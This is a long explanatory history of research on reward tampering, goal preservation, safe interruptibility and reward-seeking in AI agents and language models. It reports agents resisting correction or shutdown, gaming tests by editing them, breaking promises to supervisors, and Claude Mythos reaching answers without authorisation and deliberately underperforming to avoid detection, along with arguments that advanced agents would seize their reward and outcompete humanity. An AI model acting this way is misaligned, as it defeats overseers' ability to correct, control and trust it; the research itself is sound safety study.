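Omohundro had argued that an agent would protect its goal, because a changed goal would work against the present one. In 2016, Everitt, Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter showed that this depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. It matters whether the agent judges future events by its present utility function or by the one it will have by then, and whether it realises that a modified self will act differently.

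Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose ten games remain, the agent gets a utility of 1 for each win, and it expects to win six. If it enters the command, it will have no reason to play well and will lose every game. The table shows how three kinds of agent value the two options.

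| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either its present or its modified self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to go on playing as well as before, so it is indifferent to the change and might enter the command by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone.

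Reinforcement learners are usually hedonistic in this sense, because they try to maximise whatever utility they receive at each moment. Designers who assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent. In the worst case, a hedonistic agent that has rewritten its goal tries only to survive, like Ring and Orseau's agent with a delusion box.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. Hibbard had proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, so it does not matter how the agent chooses between equally good ones. Designers also don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty could prevent useful changes like faster code.

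Everitt and his co-authors call part of this "nearly tautological". An agent that judges every change by its present goal will not make a change it judges to be bad. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification will do.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If it learns its values by updating that function, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess-playing agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

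### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the semimeasure loss in AIXI's prior as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. This loss, which researchers had treated as a technical nuisance, is the probability missing from the prior because some programs stop producing output. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again.

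They compared this with a more familiar model, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of 0 forever. They proved that any given policy has the same value in both models, since missing probability and a reward of 0 both add nothing to an expected total. An agent can therefore account for a risk of death without any explicit concept of death.

The result also has the strange consequence that subtracting the same amount from every reward can make an agent choose death. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 in each of the next ten cycles, or jump off a cliff and die at once. Staying is worth 5 and jumping 0, so it stays. If every reward is 1 lower, staying is worth −5 and the agent jumps, because a dead agent receives no rewards and jumping is therefore still worth 0.

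Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it changes the value of all plans equally. This is no longer true if some plans end early. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. They assume that some available action has a nonzero value. Designers could avoid the problem by including an explicit death state and lowering its reward along with all the others.

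AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving makes it overconfident that the environment is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one kills it with a probability of 10% in each cycle. The chance of surviving 20 cycles in the dangerous environment is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AIXI is still alive after 20 cycles, its probability for the dangerous environment has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if that environment is the real one. Only its own death would be evidence of the danger, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero for the actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk.

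This does not make AIXI certain that it could survive anything. If it never jumps off the cliff, the hypotheses that the jump is safe and that it is deadly predict the same observations, so AIXI may still believe that a jump would kill it.

Martin and colleagues thought that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, because an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it was able to, perhaps before it could make itself superintelligent. Designers would not have to forbid an act and stop the agent from getting round the rule, but they would need to give it a safe way to destroy itself. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that a suicidal agent could be dangerous, since it might, for example, provoke people into destroying it. An agent that destroys itself as soon as it becomes capable would also be of little use to anyone who wanted a capable agent.

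### The same quantity as ignorance

Nine years later, Hutter himself questioned this interpretation. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter wrote in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they knew of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops may simply have failed as a predictor. In that case, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and any continuation is possible.

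The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. It needs a rule for choosing actions based on this set. Wyeth and Hutter studied the Choquet integral, which in this setting gives a plan's expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the two interpretations agree, because the worst future and death both give zero reward. They can disagree if every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The first cycle's reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later cycle's weight is half the previous one.

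| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The second column excludes any reward after the interaction ends. The third includes an assumed reward of 1 per cycle after that point, the lowest possible here. An agent that expects to die chooses action 1, and one that is merely ignorant chooses action 2.

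The pessimistic rule also stops a change of reward scale from making an agent suicidal. In the cliff example, if rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation after a jump gives a reward of −1 in each of the ten cycles. Jumping is then worth −10 and staying is worth −5, so the agent stays, as it did on the original scale.

Wyeth and Hutter's broader aim was to let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. They proved that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to its value. Without continuity there may be no optimal policy, as with Hutter's immortal agent that always gains by putting off its holiday. They also showed that the pessimistic values can be easier to approximate by computer than those based on death. But they did not think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst,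 and they described their analysis as exploratory.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent that treats interruptions as lost reward may learn to avoid them. Orseau, who had moved from Paris to Google DeepMind by 2016, studied the problem with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and MIRI. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for trying to fetch a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

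Orseau and Armstrong solved this by making an interruption part of the agent instead of its environment. When someone presses the button, a separate interruption policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often this happens, it still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. More precisely, the value of its own policy must approach that of the best policy without interruptions.

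Two standard forms of temporal difference learning differ on this point. Both estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. But after the agent receives reward r and moves to state s′, they adjust the estimate towards different targets.

- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

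Suppose the robot has just gone outside, for which it gets no reward. Fetching a box from there is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and the discount is 0.9. The target for Q-learning is always 0.9, because it uses the best available action even if the interruption policy makes the robot stop. The target for Sarsa is 0.9 without an interruption and 0 with one, so it averages 0.45 if the robot is interrupted half the time. If staying indoors is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out, but the Sarsa robot stays in.

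Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa can be made so with a simple change, which is to use the action the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one forced on it. They also proved that an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, which is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

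One condition is that interruptions must not stop the agent from exploring, so at first the button sometimes has to fail, which is awkward for a safety device. In one version of the theorem, the button can work with a probability of 1 − 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state, which is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents.

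The robot must also register the interruption as an action it chose. If a person picks the robot up and carries it inside, as in the original example, even Q-learning treats the lost box as part of the task.

MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) called the result a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of designing agents that accept correction. But while a safely interruptible agent has no incentive to disable its interruption button to avoid being interrupted, it also has no incentive to keep the button working if it gets in the way of something else.

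### Rewards that may be wrong

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward. The next year, Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Hutter and Legg, who had defined universal intelligence in Lugano, were now studying how a reward signal can mislead an agent.

In their model, each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function determines how the two differ in each state. The model covers deliberate wireheading, software bugs and badly chosen rewards. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy but lost every race. A household robot might find that standing in the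 shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can do well in every world. Every possible world has a counterpart with the same observations in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. An agent cannot tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both. If it averages a true reward of 0.8 in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

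They then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that many have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An ordinary reinforcement learner can still fail almost completely, because it may settle in the shower. More surprisingly, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can fail in the same way. The only evidence about the shower's reward comes from being in the shower, so the agent can't discover that the reward it observes there is false. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per cycle.

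One remedy is therefore to let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote, provided it can ask about that state from more than 2q others. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough, since at least three must be correct. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory.

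Careful human evaluations and stories can meet these conditions because people can describe any situation from almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from their actions, is a borderline case because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. The remedy also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, so a vote will not help if the human evaluators are wrong about showers wherever they are.

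The other remedy, a quantiliser, needs no extra information. It is an idea from Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and it picks at random among options whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of taking the option with the highest. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the quantiliser's average regret in the simplified setting is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that showed 1 but was worth 0. After a million cycles, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01. Quantilisers with three thresholds had similar observed rewards but true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77. With only one good square, their true rewards fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. The method depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, but a very capable agent might find many ways to corrupt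 its reward.

### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

In the 2017 model, corruption was a fixed property of each state. Everitt and Hutter next considered agents that cause the corruption themselves, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), written with Krakovna and Ramana Kumar. They thought earlier proposals, including safe interruptibility, had not made an agent's incentives clear enough. By the time of the 2021 revision, Everitt and Hutter also worked at DeepMind.

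They drew each design as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, one path leads from an action through the state of the world to the reward. Another goes through the program that calculates the reward, so the agent may have a reason to alter that program. Because an arrow shows only a possible effect, a diagram can prove only that a motive is absent.

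The simplest fix removes the second path. An ordinary agent maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the version of the reward function in force then. With the fix, the agent instead maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), where Θ_k is the version in force at time k, when the agent decides. It then gains nothing directly by changing later versions. Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Schmidhuber, who "may have been the first to encounter" the problem when he designed the Gödel machine.

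They illustrate the designs with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A visit to the user's square corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself.

| Design | What the agent does | Main condition or cost |
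|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects valuable and collects both | Tampers with the reward function |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects mistakes from correction |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores future changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Does not protect the function from accidents |
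| Treats the user's feedback as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants |
| Predicts what the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a safe policy | Collects diamonds | Agent must be able to learn how the user makes updates |

The second design is the realistic agent, which Everitt and Hutter recommended in 2016 because it does not damage its own goal. The third closely resembles the ignorant agent. Its ignorance about future changes is useful here because it leaves people free to correct a mistake. Which design is better depends on whether an accidental change or a wrong initial goal is the greater danger.

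The conclusions also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The agents in the last two rows have an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes, and the diagrams do not rule out interrogating the user by force.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function, as with the delusion box. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to the agent's entire history could prevent this by rewarding only the exact sequence of actions that completes the task, but designers who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it.

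Another option is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, as in Hibbard's model-based utility functions. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs, but retraining can change how the agent stores them. If (0.9, 0.1) used to mean that a diamond was probably in the goal area and now means that it probably isn't, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

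All these fixes leave open how to specify a good reward. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that a trained system pursues the objective in the diagram, setting aside the possibility that training gives it a different one. They wanted designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, because they did not expect locks or encryption to hold back a sufficiently capable one.

### From Canberra to the laboratories

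Several of these researchers continued working on these problems in industry. Leike went from Canberra to DeepMind, then to OpenAI and later to Anthropic. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general approach to alignment, in which a system learns a reward function from human feedback and a reinforcement learner then maximises it. Everitt and Hutter's work on tampering complements this approach because it addresses how to stop the learner from interfering with the feedback or the learned function. Filan went to Berkeley for a doctorate and started AXRP, a podcast on alignment research.

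Hutter kept his post in Canberra when he joined DeepMind, where Legg and Orseau already worked. DeepMind published the rocks-and-diamonds grid in a collection of small test environments for AI safety. *REALab* (2020), a platform based on the model of corrupted rewards, let Kumar and others test whether agents tamper with their feedback.

The work on death concerned AIXI and depended on its prior over all programs, the Solomonoff prior. The later theorems on corrupted rewards and the analysis of tampering assume a finite number of states, and the tampering analysis does not use the Solomonoff prior. These changes made the ideas easier to apply to ordinary reinforcement learners, including the Q-learning agents in the 2017 experiments. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues still listed practical, scalable versions of their designs as an important next step.

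## Whether a capable agent will seize control of its reward (2019 to 2026)

Everitt and colleagues' diagrams show when an agent may have a motive to tamper with its reward, but not whether it will act on that motive. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent probably will. By then, Cohen and Hutter had spent about three years designing idealised agents that would not tamper with their reward.

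### Two explanations of the same reward

Cohen and colleagues imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. At least two hypotheses about what determines this reward fit all the agent's data. The reward could be the number on the box (the task hypothesis) or whatever number the camera sees (the signal hypothesis). Both predict the same reward as long as the camera has a clear view of the box, so more training in the same conditions cannot show the agent which is correct.

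The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.6 per cycle by doing its job, or 600 in total if it never tests. The test takes one cycle. If the signal hypothesis is right, the agent earns 1 in that cycle and can keep the paper there for the rest, earning 1,000 in total. If the task hypothesis is right, it earns nothing in that cycle at worst and returns to its job, earning 599.4 in total. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%.

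The result will support the signal hypothesis, because the computer receives whatever the camera captures. Trainers could enter a reward of 0 whenever they catch the agent with the paper. But that punishment also reaches the agent through the signal, so the agent may learn only that getting caught lowers the signal. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, which were given a delusion box, this agent discovers the opportunity from ordinary data.

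Once the agent can keep the signal at 1, it has the same reason as Ring and Orseau's mortal agent to reduce even a tiny risk of interruption, which could harm people who do not threaten it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

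The argument needs the following premises.

| Premise | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | Its abilities might be narrow |
| It understands when learning is worth the cost, and acts accordingly | A trained network might follow habits instead of planning |
| It has no strong initial bias towards the task hypothesis | Training on human writing might give it one |
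| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Close supervision or a short working life could make a test expensive |
| Some course of action open to the agent would secure the signal | An agent with few possible actions might have none |
| A sufficiently advanced agent usually beats less capable opponents if winning is possible | People might have too large a head start |

These are all empirical claims about the systems people will build, although AIXI satisfies the second by definition. The purely logical step is that no data from before the first test can distinguish the hypotheses. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* accepts that an AI restricted to simple actions might have no way to seize the reward signal, but suggests that internet access could make many complex actions available.

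For a language model, the premise about bias seems the most doubtful, because the model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people mean when they set a task. But the bias would have to be very strong to stop the agent from testing. In the example, even a 99% probability for the task hypothesis would not be enough.

### Agents with less to gain

The agent also has less reason to test when less time remains. With 10 cycles left instead of 1,000, it would test only if it assigned the signal hypothesis a probability above 13%. In 2020, Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter published a design that uses this effect by having the agent maximize only near-term reward.

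Their agent works in episodes. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, reads its output on a screen and types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximise only the reward it gets before then. If it persuaded the operator to go out and buy it a faster computer, the episode would be over and its total reward fixed before the operator reached the shop. The agent therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room, though it may still flatter or deceive the operator.

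This works only if the agent understands its situation correctly. It might instead believe that an episode's reward is whatever the computer's records eventually show, and somebody outside could alter those records years later. This signal hypothesis also fits all the data. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore used a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they need. A hypothesis that predicts how an action will affect the records years later has to model the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory.

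They proved that with a heavy enough penalty, the probability that the agent eventually settles on hypotheses in which outside events do not affect its reward can be as close to 1 as the designers want. They also proved that in the limit it performs at least as well as a human who sometimes takes over to help it explore. The safety theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.
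- The room prevents the agent from affecting the outside world until the door opens.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which outside events matter needs more memory than the true one.

The assumption about memory is partly empirical, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter looked for evidence for it. The theorem applies to an idealised agent with far more computing power than any real machine, and it does not cover how the agent behaves before it has settled on a harmless hypothesis.

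Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, can plan for the long term. It selects hypotheses in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. It then scores each policy by its expected reward under the selected hypothesis that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

For example, suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A familiar action is worth 0.6 under all of them. A new action is worth 1 under the first, 0.9 under the second and 0 under the third. With a threshold of 95%, the agent considers only the first two and takes the new action, whose worst value is 0.9. With a threshold of 99.5%, it considers all three and takes the familiar action.

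Cohen and Hutter proved that, with a probability as high as the designers choose, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an unprecedented kind of event. The designers do not have to list the events they fear, and the guarantee covers seizing the reward signal as long as nobody has done so before. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include ones in which everything is normal until the unprecedented event and rewards are as low as possible afterward. This threat of low rewards keeps the agent from causing such an event. Leike and Hutter had used a similar threat to show how a bad prior can cripple AIXI.

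A pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so this one can hand control to a human mentor. Its policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. However, it avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones. Its caution about unprecedented events also gives it no reason to avoid harmful acts that have a precedent, so the mentor has to be careful.

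### Staying close to a trusted imitator

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning use a simpler safeguard. They start with a model that has learned to imitate human text, then train it further while penalising it for choosing words to which the original model gives a low probability. The penalty is meant to keep the system close to what people would do, so that it cannot do anything too strange even if its reward is wrong.

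In 2024, Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, showed that this protection is weaker than it appears if the imitator is a Bayesian model. Suppose a trusted person would take a harmful action only one time in 1,000. If the penalty were calculated from the person's true probabilities, an agent that took the action 100 times in a row would incur a penalty of about 1,000 bits, so a limit of 20 bits would prevent this.

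But the imitator can only predict what the person would do, and its predictions are uncertain in situations unlike any it has seen. Suppose it assigns a probability of 2^(−20) to the hypothesis that the person would always take the harmful action in this situation. The agent's total penalty for always taking that action then never exceeds 20 bits, however long it continues. The imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence of how the person behaves, so after the first few harmful actions it assigns a higher probability to further ones.

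A universal imitator gives simple patterns of behaviour a fairly high prior probability, so an agent can reach a new situation and then follow almost any simple policy with little penalty. Cohen and his co-authors also trained a language model with this kind of penalty and found evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they considered current systems too weak to show the full failure. They proposed changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that the agent also avoids actions when it is unsure whether the trusted person would take them.

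### Whether reward becomes a network's goal

All these results concern agents that choose actions because they expect reward. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that trained networks need not work this way. AIXI's formula contains the reward, but a neural network's designers use reward only to adjust the network during training. Each adjustment strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

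*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to grab any trash that appears near the centre of its view. The robot learned this pattern because grabbing trash brought reward, but the pattern does not refer to reward. If the robot never interfered with its reward signal during training, then training never strengthened a tendency to do so. A robot that cared about trash might even avoid pressing a button that gave it reward, because doing so could train it to care about something else.

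This is a good objection to the idea that any system trained by reinforcement learning must want reward. It does not refute Cohen and colleagues' argument, which is about an agent that plans and has to infer its goal from data, but it raises the question of whether training produces such agents. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, accepts that reward-seeking need not develop even in an infinitely long training run, since a model could memorise a good action for every situation. It then examines when training would favour reward-seeking anyway.

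The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it does not. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, the expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where s is the average reward of a reward-seeking attempt and l that of the others. Training tends to raise p while s is greater than l, but it also improves the skills behind l. Suppose p starts at 1%, s at 0.8 and l at 0.5. In a single environment, the model may learn enough local tricks to raise l to 0.8 while reward-seeking is still rare, and the pressure then disappears.

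Varied training can change this. If the habit of asking what the grader wants carries over between environments, a thousand environments strengthen the same habit, while a trick learned in one may be useless in the rest. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, given enough environments. The result holds only if reward-seeking brings more reward on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and is not reward-seeking, so varied training should strengthen many general skills that designers want.

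### Traits that spread without direct reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread by selection. Suppose half of a model's attempts mention the grader and earn 0.7 on average, while the other half earn 0.5. If training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises to 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.6, or about 58%. This happens even if mentioning the grader has no effect on the reward and only tends to occur in better attempts. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that never appeared in the reward function rose when positively correlated with reward and fell when negatively correlated. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, which fits Turner's point about actions that a robot never tries.

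In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research presented a general framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls the framework trait selection decomposition and reports tests of it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

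This complicates the obvious remedy for mistakes like the one in Yudkowsky's tank story, which is to add training examples in which the right and wrong rules give different answers. A model that works out what each grader wants will score well on the new examples too, so more variety could strengthen reward-seeking instead of removing it.

The prediction is that training pushes models towards reward-seeking, which does not imply that every model will become a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally. According to the paper, it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise, partly because some training techniques help the intended motives score almost as well.

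### Teaching models what their graders want

A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preferences.

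The reversal matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. The documents also described what each authority preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

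They then studied four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Most of the preferences concerned trivial programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the later models were not simply becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

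In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before reading any of them, so its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

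Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. During that training, the models had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. On a choice between two ways of writing a list, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents had not mentioned that kind of cheating, which suggests the models had learned something more general than how to edit test files.

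The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Training may affect models differently, or the documents may not have worked properly on a new model, which Højmark and colleagues had warned could explain a negative result.

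### How much of the argument the experiments test

The o3 results answer part of Turner's objection, because at least one trained network came to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader, and that suppressing them changes its behaviour and lowers its reward in training.

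But a model that uses single quotation marks because the grader likes them is still trying to earn a good judgement, which is different from seizing control of the reward signal. The documents also described what each authority wanted, so the models did not have to form the two hypotheses themselves or find a way to test them.

Redwood's models come closer to Cohen and colleagues' agent because they altered the tests that determined their reward. Claude Mythos also comes closer in a case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's report on the model, in which it interfered with an evaluation and tried to avoid detection. It gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

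These cases make it more plausible that a capable system will find and use a way to interfere with its evaluation, but they do not test whether it would then defend its control against people. Most of Højmark and colleagues' tasks were short programming exercises, where the model had no long stream of future reward to protect and little to gain from acquiring energy or other resources.

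## Universal AI as a theory of large trained models (2023 to 2026)

The language models in those experiments had learned to predict text before anyone trained them with rewards. Several researchers at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Orseau, argue that this first stage moves a network towards Solomonoff's predictor. If they are right, the theory from Lugano also describes, at least roughly, part of what AI companies already build.

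### How training can produce a Bayesian predictor

Developers train such a network by penalising it for giving low probability to the symbol that actually comes next. If the network gave that symbol probability p, its loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

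Suppose the training data are sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from coins that land heads nine times in ten and half from coins that land heads one time in ten, but the sequences aren't labelled. For the first toss, the network does best by giving heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability of the first kind of coin is 0.9, so the best prediction for heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that minimises its loss must output 0.82, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Its predictions change while its weights stay fixed, much as a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

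If we replace the two kinds of coin with all the programs for a universal machine, and choose the bits of each program at random, the best prediction is Solomonoff's, rescaled to add up to one. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning Universal Predictors* that training on such data leads to this predictor in the limit. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent this predictor and a training method that finds it, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

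### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried a finite version. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, a variant of the one Legg and Veness had used to test agents. Because some programs run forever, they stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The types included transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, which Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter had published in 1997.

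For comparison, they trained other networks on simpler data for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions for the random programs, but his predictor's total loss on a sequence is limited by the length of the program that produced it, so a 40-bit program means a loss of at most 40 bits. All the networks had losses below a limit of this kind, and larger networks did better. The limit was loose, however, so this does not show that the networks came close to Solomonoff's predictor.

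Two further tests measured how general the networks were. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate at 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained on those tasks or on the simpler data failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. A predictor that has learned the rule behind a sequence should continue it correctly to any length, so these transformers had probably learned something narrower.

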